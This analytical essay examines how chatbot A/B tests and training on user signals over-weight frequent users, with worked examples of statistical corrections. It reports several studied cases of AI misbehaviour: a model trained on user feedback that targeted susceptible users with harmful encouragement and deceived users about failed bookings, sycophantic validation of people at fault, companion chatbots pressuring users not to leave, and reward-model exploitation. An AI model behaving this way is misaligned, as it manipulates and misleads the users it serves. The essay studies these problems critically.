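A company can use an A/B test to choose between existing versions of a model based on how people use them. It can also train on records of that use, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Each message or rating can then change how the model answers.

Training can draw far more information from users than a launch decision does. The decision to launch or shelve a version is a single yes-or-no choice, so it conveys at most one bit of information, however many people were in the test. Choosing the best of five candidates conveys about 2.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of five). Meta's eight tests of new models for its AI characters conveyed at most eight bits in total.

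Chai Research runs an app where people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. Around the time of its 2023 experiments, the company wrote on its blog that it served more than 70 million answers a day. Users asked for a different answer about 20% of the time (14 million retries a day), edited 3% of answers (2.1 million) and gave 1% a star rating (700,000). Many of these signals are noisy or repeat one another, so each carries much less than one useful bit. But each is attached to a particular answer, whereas a launch decision applies to a whole version, including its good and bad answers. A model trained on the signals can therefore learn which answers people replace and in what circumstances.

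### How heavy users fill a training set

Companies usually train on a sample of their users' messages. If they draw messages at random, then on average

a person's share of the examples = messages that person sent ÷ messages everyone sent

In the invented population, a daily user sends 126 messages a week and a monthly user sends 0.7, so the daily user supplies 180 times as many training examples. The 100 daily users together supply 87% of the examples, which is also their weight in a test that counts total messages.

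The gap between individual users widens with time, because a training set can hold months or years of messages. A daily user who stays for a year sends about 6,570 messages, while a monthly user who leaves after three months sends about nine in total.

WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models that other researchers have used for fine-tuning, shows how lopsided such data can be. Before analysing it, Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 internet addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations each. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about a fifth of the conversations. Some probably belonged to offices or automated scripts, but individuals also repeat themselves. Gupta and colleagues describe one user who held more than 30 similar conversations about the same fictional news editor, revising the story each time.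 A model fine-tuned on an unfiltered sample would be trained on many versions of that story.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a newer method that needs no ratings. It builds on the observation that a model often gives a better answer after seeing the user's next message, which may point out a mistake or a missed instruction. The method trains the model to give that better answer the first time. People who write more follow-up messages supply more of this training data, while someone who gives up after a bad answer supplies none.

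### Chai's reward models

Chai's experiments are a simple example of how a company can learn from use without asking users for their opinions. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, began with a version of the open model GPT-J fine-tuned on novels. They derived labels automatically from 50 million partial conversations. One rule marked the last answer or two before the user stopped writing as unengaging and all earlier answers as engaging. Another marked an answer as bad if the user asked for a replacement.

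The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a much smaller model that predicts how a user will react to an answer. Whenever a user wrote a message, the chatbot generated four answers, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. GPT-J did not change. Like an A/B test, this method selects between candidates, but it does so for every answer rather than once per launch.

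The data contain one example for each answer the chatbot gave. If the last two answers in a conversation count as unengaging, a conversation with 100 answers supplies 98 engaging examples and a conversation with ten supplies eight, but both supply two unengaging ones. Long conversations therefore supply most of the engaging examples.

Of the 531,044 conversations on Chai on October 25, 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Those 500 or so longest conversations contained more messages than the shortest half combined. Users who did not pay could send at most 70 messages a day, so paying users could supply more training examples. Chai says that it sampled across dates and model types, but mentions no limit per user.

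Increasing the training set from 62,000 examples to 24 million raised the gain in conversation length to about 50%. Each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points, compared with five for a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model.

### Why conversation length stood in for retention

Chai's main goal was day-30 retention, the share of new users who send a message on the thirtieth day after they join. Measuring it requires keeping each group on the same model for a month, and a bad model can put people off throughout that time. Chai therefore used average conversation length as a faster substitute, assuming that people who enjoy a chatbot will both talk to it for longer and come back. A length test on a mix of new and existing users could finish in twelve hours. Only a model that beat the previous record for length went on to a retention test, which split new users into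 groups of at least 10,000.

The paper's headline results are that the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. These figures come from different experiments. The 30-day test compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
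| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The margins of error are about 4.5 points, so the order of the other two is uncertain, but both did clearly better on retention than their gains in length would suggest. If Chai had tested that model first and applied its rule strictly, neither of the others would have reached a retention test.

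One possible reason is that people also end conversations to go to work or to bed, while asking for a replacement is a direct sign that they disliked the answer. Length and retention also weight people differently, because average length is calculated over conversations and retention over new users. Chai left conversations of more than 100 messages out of the average because a few very long ones would have made it unstable, but the training data, as described, still included them. Day-30 retention still favours daily users, as any exact-day measure does.

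A chatbot that maximises replies can also become less pleasant. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They trained models on 3.1 million user messages to predict different reactions, and used each model to choose the best of 20 candidate answers. Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content.

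| Reaction used to choose answers | Lead over ordinary answers | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary answers) | | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user replies joyfully with at least five words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of comparisons that the chosen answer won minus the share it lost. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first reward model may have favoured answers that provoked people into writing back. Crowdworkers did not prefer that model's choices to the ordinary answers. They did prefer answers chosen to draw long replies, although these were also more often unfriendly.

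### Meta's user-signal models

Meta gave usage a smaller role in training its AI characters. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, trained annotators compare two answers to the same conversation and choose the more engaging one. A preference model learns from their choices, and its scores are the main reward when Meta trains the chatbot. Usage still affects which conversations the chatbot is trained on, because many of them come from real users.

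Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, react with a love emoji, a thumbs up or a thumbs down, or give written feedback. It kept only the models for continuing and thumbs up, which had performed most consistently. When Meta generates several answers to a user's message and picks one for the chatbot to imitate, these two models help rank them. Meta did not use the models as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training.

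Meta gives four reasons for this limit. Users often rate the final answer but not a clarifying question, so a thumbs model learns to favour long answers over questions. They also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a chat, when people often exchange thanks and good wishes, so the model learns to favour flattery. The ratio of positive to negative signals varies with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a model can score well by recognising the type rather than the quality of the answer. A model can also infer a user's mood from earlier messages and rate the latest answer higher or lower because of it.

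Meta also became more careful after V12, whose depth fell by 2.9% in its A/B test. The preference model scored V12's answer above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations that staff and contractors held inside the company. Meta concluded that training had pushed V12 towards answers that the reward model scored highly but that users did not find more engaging. The reward model had learned from a limited set of comparisons, and V12's answers had moved beyond what they covered.

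Meta now aims to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Its own results only weakly support this limit, because V11 and V14 had win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on user conversations, yet both produced large gains in breadth and depth. V12 stands out more clearly for the gap between its two scores, and it was the only version since launch to fall well below 50% on internal conversations.

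V12 is not evidence about heavy users, because Meta has not published how many people supplied the conversations behind its preference model.

### A cap per character but none per user

Before training, Meta reduces its traffic to a manageable sample that is ideally proportional to the whole. At least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, and no character may supply more than 3%. Meta also monitors language, region, purpose, conversation length, and the quality and difficulty of prompts. Its list of key constraints does not include a cap per user, although Meta may apply constraints it has not listed.

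Without the cap on characters, a few popular ones could dominate the training data. Character.AI, a rival service that lets people create characters, shows a similar imbalance. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that 1.6% of the characters in its sample accounted for more than 80% of interactions.

Capping each character's share of the examples does little to limit heavy users' share. In the invented population, each of the 100 daily users sends less than 1% of all messages. If each talked only to a private character, none of those characters would reach the 3% cap, and the daily users would still supply 87% of the examples. The minimum for first turns lowers that share only to 86% if everyone holds one conversation per active day.

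Meta also removes near-duplicate prompts, which should limit the influence of someone who asks for the same story thirty times, but not of someone who writes thirty different prompts.

Sampling rules that aren't based on who the users are can also change whose conversations the model learns from. To train its chatbot on difficult cases, Meta tried selecting the prompts whose answers had the lowest average scores. But longer conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, and the rule over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold. Meta switched to selecting the prompts whose answers varied most in score.

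### When a model treats users differently

An A/B test ends with one version for everyone, so a small group can usually get what it wants only if others want it too or don't mind. Training on usage signals does not have this limit, because one model can answer different people differently.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, whom the background text described as gullible or overdependent, rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This still happened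 when the text did not call them gullible, as long as something distinguished them from other users.

Precautions helped only partly. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did not prevent the behaviour. Filtering out harmful examples with another model worked better in some settings. But when a travel booking had failed, the trained model stopped lying about the failure and began talking users out of the trip. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

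An A/B test would probably miss such behaviour too. If the 2% normally write as much as other people, and they sent 10% more messages while nobody else changed, total messages would rise by about 0.2%. The test would show this small gain and no sign of harm. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so how often this happens in deployed chatbots is unknown.

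Later work shows that when a model cannot tell users apart, training it with some who want validation can make it more lenient towards others. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to comfort simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the model before and after training, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Before training, it sided with 34% of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault. That figure stayed about the same after training with no validation-seekers among the simulated users, and rose by three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers.

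Endorsement rose almost as much for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no request (13 points). The model was still about as good at distinguishing posters who were at fault from those who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more often. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model almost always endorsed people seeking validation and became stricter with most other people.

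These results suggest that usage weights matter most when a model cannot identify what a user wants. If validation-seekers were 10% of people but sent 40% of the messages, sampling by message would make them 40% of the training mix. Zhang and colleagues' estimate implies that endorsement of people at fault would then rise by 12 to 16 points, compared with three or four if each person counted equally. Nobody has shown that heavy users seek validation more than light users do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* provides the nearest evidence. It found that the heaviest users triggered classifiers for emotional involvement more often than a comparison group, but emotional involvement is not the same as wanting to be told one is right.

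### Can selection alone shape a chatbot?

Some people doubt that A/B tests have had much effect on how chatbots behave. Engineers choose the training data, the reward signals and the instructions, while a launch decision adds at most one bit of information. The test can only accept or reject the candidates engineers have made, so it cannot produce a chatbot that flatters people if none of the candidates does.

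But small choices in the same direction add up. Suppose a company tests five candidates at a time and launches the one with the best retention. The candidates' flattery varies randomly around that of the current version, with a standard deviation of one unit, and only flattery affects retention. The winner will on average be about 1.2 units more flattering than the current version. If each new set of candidates starts from the last winner, flattery will rise by about 23 units over 20 launches. If the company picked a candidate at random each time, flattery would typically end up four or five units from where it started, in either direction. If it tested one candidate at a time and launched it only if it did better than the current version, flattery would rise by about eight units over 20 tests.

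Real selection for flattery is weaker, because many traits affect retention. If ten independent traits mattered equally, 20 rounds of choosing the best of five would raise flattery by about seven units, and the other nine traits, which might include accuracy and speed, would account for the rest of the gain. Errors in the tests would reduce the gain further. The rise in flattery therefore depends on the number of rounds and on how much of the difference between candidates comes from flattery. No company has published enough to estimate either.

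Counting one bit per launch also leaves out what staff learn from tests. They see which metrics improved and by how much, and can design the next candidates accordingly. Meta A/B tests training methods as well as finished models. In one test, a new reinforcement learning method raised breadth by 1.52% over the old one, and Meta adopted it. In another, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic raised depth by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions. One such result can affect every later model, and if the metric gives heavy users more weight, that weighting can carry over too.

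Selection and training also reinforce each other when both use the same signals, as OpenAI's did with thumbs ratings, and errors in the signals can build up from one round to the next. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations lasting from two weeks to a year, retraining small models every night on task attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. Across 97 two-week runs on a simulated online shop, the share of failed attempts in a model's training data strongly predicted how badly the model ended up (rank correlation −0.81). In one set of five runs, the judge mistook polite remarks from disappointed users for approval, and three of the models collapsed after the first night's training.

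The lessons could also be wrong even when the judge interpreted users correctly. In a customer service simulation, customers could see the conversation but not whether the agent had completed the task, and 80% of the lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

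## Reading a gain: does coming back mean the user benefited?

In Kongsilp's simulation, the judge took a customer's thanks as proof that the agent had done its job. Return visits may be better evidence than thanks because they take the user's time. But a return rate doesn't separate users who benefited from those who came back out of habit, because they had come to depend on the product, or because yesterday's answer didn't solve the problem.

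### The case for counting returns

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* on August 4, 2025, about three months after it withdrew the sycophantic update. The company says it does not judge success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

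Return visits may be better evidence of benefit than minutes spent. A long conversation may mean that the chatbot is interesting or that it is slow to get to the point. Someone who comes back the next week has had time to send the email or cook the recipe the chatbot helped with, and has chosen to use it again over other things they could be doing.

Economists call this inference revealed preference. If someone could have had B and chose A, they presumably value A at least as much. The inference is stronger when the alternatives are easy to reach and the person knows what they are getting. Free chatbots meet these conditions fairly well, since a dissatisfied user can open a rival's chatbot in seconds. A chatbot that remembers past conversations is harder to leave, though. The argument also has a moral side, because it lets people judge for themselves what is good for them.

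An alternative is to ask people whether the chatbot helps them, but surveys have their own biases. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports 4,076 responses to a short pop-up questionnaire. It cautions that people chose whether to answer, and that their answers may reflect how they see themselves more than what they do. The pop-up also appeared only on the website, although the study focused on a voice feature that OpenAI first released on phones. Like an A/B test, a questionnaire inside a product cannot reach people who have stopped using it.

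### Sessions that outlast their value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question the assumption that people do what they want. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

They model such a person as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the latest item and reaches for the next one. The considered self weighs the whole session against other uses of the time, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the person really wants. Their model describes someone going through a feed of posts or videos, but a chatbot's replies could play the same role. It has four quantities:

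- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then takes the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first, the considered self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. In the second, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on, for *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs *W*, because the person gains nothing and loses the time. Therefore

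average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The considered self foresees the second phase and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

When *p* is zero, there is no second phase. A rise in *q* then makes sessions both longer and more valuable, so revealed preference works. The table shows the effect of changing only *p*, with *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5.

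| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Net benefit per session | Does the person visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.85 | None | None | No |

Sessions can become three times as long while the user's benefit falls to nothing, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a company can change, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit. A company that measured only session length would see steady gains and then an abrupt departure. Until then, it could not tell whether *p* or *q* was rising.

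In this model, visits are better evidence of benefit than long sessions, because the considered self decides whether to visit. A visit shows that the person expects to gain something, but not how much. In the table, the person keeps coming while their benefit falls from 4 to 1, so the return rate would not change.

The benefit is also relative to what else the person could do. Someone with nobody else to talk to has a low *W* and will keep visiting a chatbot that offers them little. The person in the table keeps visiting until *p* passes 0.8, but someone with an alternative twice as good (*W* = 2) would stop once *p* passed 0.5. So as a product becomes more moreish, it loses the people with the best alternatives first, and the sessions of those who remain get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies watch the number of visitors as well as session length.

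The model assumes that people visit only after careful thought, which is doubtful for an app that someone opens in every idle moment. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow impulse to influence returns too. They use a model in which each visit makes further visits more likely for a while. A person's rate of visiting at a given moment is

*μ* + the sum over past visits of (*α*₁*β*₁*e*^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂*e*^(−*β*₂*s*))

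Here *μ* is the person's baseline visit rate and *s* is the time since the past visit. On average, the impulse left by one visit triggers *α*₁ more visits, and the usefulness of that visit triggers *α*₂ more. *β*₁ and *β*₂ set how quickly these effects fade, and the key assumption is that *β*₁ is larger, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

Suppose the effect of impulse halves every day and the effect of usefulness halves every ten days. After a week, less than 1% of the impulse effect remains, compared with 62% of the usefulness effect. A return the next day could come from either, while a return weeks later mostly reflects usefulness. This is a reason to prefer long retention windows over daily return, the measure on which OpenAI's employees said that HH did well.

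Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, prove that under certain conditions an analyst can separate the two effects using only the content of past sessions and the timing of visits. This is the best theoretical case for using return visits to measure value. But they tested the method only on synthetic data, and they say they do not model long-term addiction, in which people may come back regardless of how their last visit went. Their method therefore cannot show whether a group of regular users is satisfied or dependent.

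### Messages sent after goodbye

Experiments on companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, show that people can send more messages without enjoying it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* by examining how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving.

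In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The figure ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. The audit cannot show why the others did. Companies may have designed or trained their chatbots to hold on to people, or the chatbots may have been playing clingy characters.

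To test the effect of such replies, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could either leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
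| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea not to abandon a chatbot that exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A protest that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| A role-played grab of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

All five kinds of pressure led people to write more, and enjoyment did not explain the increase. The hint worked largely through curiosity, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people replied to the pressure. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and many did so politely. An engagement metric counts these repeated goodbyes like any other messages.

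The gain could be large enough to decide an A/B test. People said goodbye in about 12% of conversations in two of the companion chat datasets that the researchers examined. If a chatbot answered every goodbye with the hint, and users reacted as the participants did, it would gain about 0.4 messages per conversation. If conversations averaged ten messages, that would be a 4% rise, compared with 3.2% for the update in the earlier example, which 900 of 1,000 people used less.

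Measuring whether users return might correct for the crudest tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 74 for the grab and 70 for the plea, compared with 46 for a neutral reply. The hint, which had added the most messages, averaged 43, statistically indistinguishable from the neutral reply. The experiment measured only people's intentions, not whether anyone came back.

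### Flattery and the intention to return

People may also want to return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight rounds.

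In the live conversations, people whose chatbot took their side became 25% more convinced, on the rating scale, that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones.

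Yet people preferred the approving replies. Across the experiments, they rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. In the live conversations, they rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. If people acted on these intentions, a company that chose between the two versions by ratings or return visits would launch the one that made people worse at settling their disputes.

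The experiments are limited as evidence about retention. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended after a single conversation, and someone who welcomes approval once may tire of it. They had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often read neutral replies as approval, so flattery may have attracted people or disapproval may have put them off. In the live experiment, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have deserved the support.

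Cheng and colleagues also found that several traits, including use of AI, were associated with higher or lower ratings overall, but none significantly changed the effect of flattery on ratings, trust or the intention to return. This doesn't rule out a difference between heavy and light users, but it suggests that flattery could win a test even if every user counted equally. If a metric rewards flattery in all users, changing their weights would not fix it.

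### What the ChatGPT trial randomised

The most direct evidence about dependence comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Besides the survey, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports an analysis of emotional content in more than 3 million conversations, done with automated classifiers, and summarises a 28-day randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full.

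The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and separately to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

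On average, participants in the top tenths for total minutes with ChatGPT socialised less by the end of the study and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. Across the whole sample, more minutes per day were associated with more loneliness, less socialising, more dependence and more problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, age and gender.

These findings are correlational, because the researchers randomised the mode and the topics but not how long people used ChatGPT. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 to 28 minutes. Someone whose relationship ended during the month might talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier, without either causing the other. People who socialised less at the start did use it slightly more. The link between time and outcomes was also modest. Minutes of use correlated at −0.22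 with the change in socialising, so they account for only about 5% of the variance in that change.

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The randomised part of the trial gave more mixed results. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, 42% more than the 4.4 minutes spent by people with text. Yet after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, although these advantages faded with heavy use. So the version people used longest was not clearly the worst for them. This comparison needs caution, though, because the mode itself changed how long people stayed, and adjusting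 for time therefore compares people who are no longer matched by chance.

The trial provides even less evidence about return visits, because the researchers told everyone to come every day. Heavy use in the trial therefore meant more minutes rather than more days. The results also leave out the roughly 60% of recruits who did not finish.

The data from ordinary ChatGPT use fit the trial but are also correlational. In the survey, the heaviest users of the voice feature were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, though most people in both groups did not see it as a friend. Among the heavy voice users who were tracked over time, signs of emotional involvement held steady or declined for most but increased for a small minority. If dependence is growing among heavy users, it is probably in a small group that an average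 would hide.

### Four reasons for coming back

A person may return because the last visit helped, because opening the app has become routine, because they feel unable to do without it, or because the task is unfinished. A gain in the return rate can mean something different in each case.

| Reason for returning | What would make this kind of return more common |
|---|---|
| Help | More useful answers |
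| Habit | Reminders, or a regular place in the person's day |
| Dependence | A chatbot that is harder to do without |
| Unfinished task | Less complete answers |

An improvement can therefore lower the return rate. Suppose that half of the weekly users' visits in the invented population are follow-ups to questions the chatbot did not settle the first time. A new version that settled every question the first time would cut these users' active days from 300 to 150 a week. The share of days active across all 1,000 people would fall from 15.3% to 13.1%, which the company would see as a 14% loss. OpenAI recognises that less time spent can be a sign of success, and the same is true of fewer visits.

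A steady return rate is still some evidence that people expect to benefit from the product, compared with their alternatives. It does not show how much they benefit, or whether they would be better off with a version they needed less often.

How much a single return reveals also depends on how often the person visits. Habit and dependence lead to frequent use, so someone who opens a chatbot once a month probably has neither. Their return most likely means that they had something to do and thought the chatbot was a good way to do it. They may also be coming back to an unfinished task, but people usually follow up on those within days. For someone who comes every day, all four reasons would lead to a visit tomorrow, so the visit doesn't help tell them apart. The method of Agarwal and colleagues is also likely to work poorly for daily users, because they rarely leave a gap long enough for the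 effect of impulse to fade.

A usage metric records only visits and messages, and daily users supply most of both in the invented population. Weighting by frequency therefore gives the most influence to the people whose reasons for returning are hardest to tell apart. Frequent users know the product best, so their considered opinion is especially valuable. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day can judge it better than someone who has tried it twice, but the metric doesn't record that judgment.

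A company could learn more by seeing what people do when it interrupts them. On the day of its August statement, OpenAI began interrupting long sessions with reminders that asked whether it was a good time for a break. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a break makes little difference to someone who still wants to be there, but it gives someone continuing on impulse a chance to stop. If two versions had the same return rate but far more people left at the reminder in one, that version would probably be keeping people longer than they wanted.

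## Correcting the weight of heavy users

A company can reduce the influence of frequent users in several ways. The easiest only require it to rearrange data it already has. The others require a history of each person's use, or a decision about how much inequality between users to accept.

One of the earlier examples can illustrate each correction. An update leads the invented population's 100 daily users to write 5% more, its 300 weekly users 5% less and its 600 monthly users 20% less. If people come on the same days as before, a daily user writes 21 messages on an active day instead of 20, a weekly user 4.75 instead of 5, and a monthly user 2.4 instead of 3. In a seven-day test, about 425 of every 1,000 people turn up.

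| Correction | Measured effect of the update |
|---|---|
| None (total messages) | +3.2% |
| Separate results for daily, weekly and monthly users | +5%, −5% and −20% |
| Average within each person first | −0.8% |
| Cap each person at 50 messages a week | −2.3% |
| Average within each person, then weight by the chance of being enrolled | −6.3% |
| Discount total messages for inequality | −3.6% |

### Separate results for each group

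Reporting each group's result separately takes almost no extra work, and it shows that the whole gain comes from 100 people. But the company has to sort people by how often they used the chatbot before the test, for example by their active days in the previous four weeks, because the new version can change how often people use it and so move them from one group to another.

Suppose a different version has only one effect: 50 of the 300 weekly users start coming daily and write 35 messages a week instead of five. If users are sorted by their use during the test, these 50 count as heavy users and pull that group's average down from 126 messages to 96. The average for the remaining weekly users stays at five. The report would show a 24% fall among heavy users and no change among anyone else, although nobody wrote less and 50 people wrote seven times as much. If users are sorted by their use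 before the test, the daily users' average stays the same and the weekly users' average doubles.

People who have just joined have no earlier use, so they need their own group. Adding groups also raises the chance of a false positive: if a version has no real effect, the chance that at least one of three groups shows a statistically significant change is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single result. Even with separate results, someone still has to judge whether a 5% gain for 100 people is worth a 20% loss for 600.

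### Averaging within each person first

A company that wants a single number can average messages per active day for each person, then average those results across people. Wang and colleagues call this a double average. In the example, it falls from 7.93 messages to 7.87, a drop of 0.8%.

Daily users still supply 59% of this metric's value because they make up 24% of the people in the sample and each write 20 messages on an active day, compared with three for a monthly user. The double average also does not measure how often people visit. If a version led monthly users to visit half as often but write as much each time, their individual averages would not change, and the fall in visits would appear only as fewer monthly users in the sample.

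### Capping extreme values

A cap replaces any value above a threshold with the threshold. If the company counts at most 50 messages per person per week, every daily user in the example counts as 50 on both versions, so the metric no longer includes their 5% gain. Only the losses among weekly and monthly users remain, and the capped total falls by 2.3%.

The cap has to be low enough to affect the people whose influence the company wants to limit. Companies usually set it at a high percentile, but a cap at the 99th percentile would do nothing here. Nearly half of the daily users come on all seven days and send 140 messages, the most anyone sends on the current version, so more than 1% of people are at the maximum and the cap would equal it.

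Wang and Burke capped values in eBay data, where a few customers supplied much of the spending, to reduce noise rather than to equalise influence. They found that a company needs to calculate one cap from both arms together instead of a separate cap for each arm. They simulated 500 tests in which the two arms did not differ, so about 50 should have been significant at the 0.1 level by chance. Separate caps produced 79 significant results, and a single cap produced 46. The 99th percentile depends on a handful of big spenders and could be $1,069 in one arm and $947 in the other, so capping each arm at its own percentile creates a difference where none exists.

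Caps also discard information. Wang and Burke think it awkward to give a customer who spends more than a million dollars the same weight as one who spends about a thousand. The danger is greater for a chatbot. If a version were so bad that daily users wrote half as much, they would still send about 63 messages a week, so a metric capped at 50 would barely change. A company that caps messages therefore also needs separate results for heavy users.

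### Weighting by the chance of being enrolled

None of these methods accounts for the people a short test misses. Inverse-probability weighting does so indirectly, by using each person who appears to represent similar people who did not. If a person had a one in four chance of appearing, the analyst counts them four times.

In a seven-day test on the invented population, the formula of Wang and colleagues gives these weights:

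| Group | Chance of appearing | People enrolled | Weight per person | People represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | almost 100% | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Weekly users | 66% | 198 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Monthly users | 21% | 127 | 4.7 | 600 |

The weights restore each group to its true size. Applying them to the double average changes the loss from 0.8% to 6.3%, which is what the company would find if it could measure all 1,000 people. The weights can also change a gain into a loss. In the earlier example, daily users wrote two more messages per active day and monthly users wrote half a message fewer. The seven-day test showed a gain of 0.32 messages, but with the weights it shows the true fall of 0.1.

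The price is precision. When one monthly user stands for 4.7 people, that person's odd week counts 4.7 times. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise answer:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 3,395, so the 425 people provide about as much information as 295 equally weighted people would. If everyone's results are equally noisy, the margin of error grows by 20%, and the company would need 44% more people to make up for it. It could compromise by limiting each monthly user's weight to 3. That would raise the effective sample size to about 359, but monthly users would make up 49% of the weighted sample instead of 60%.

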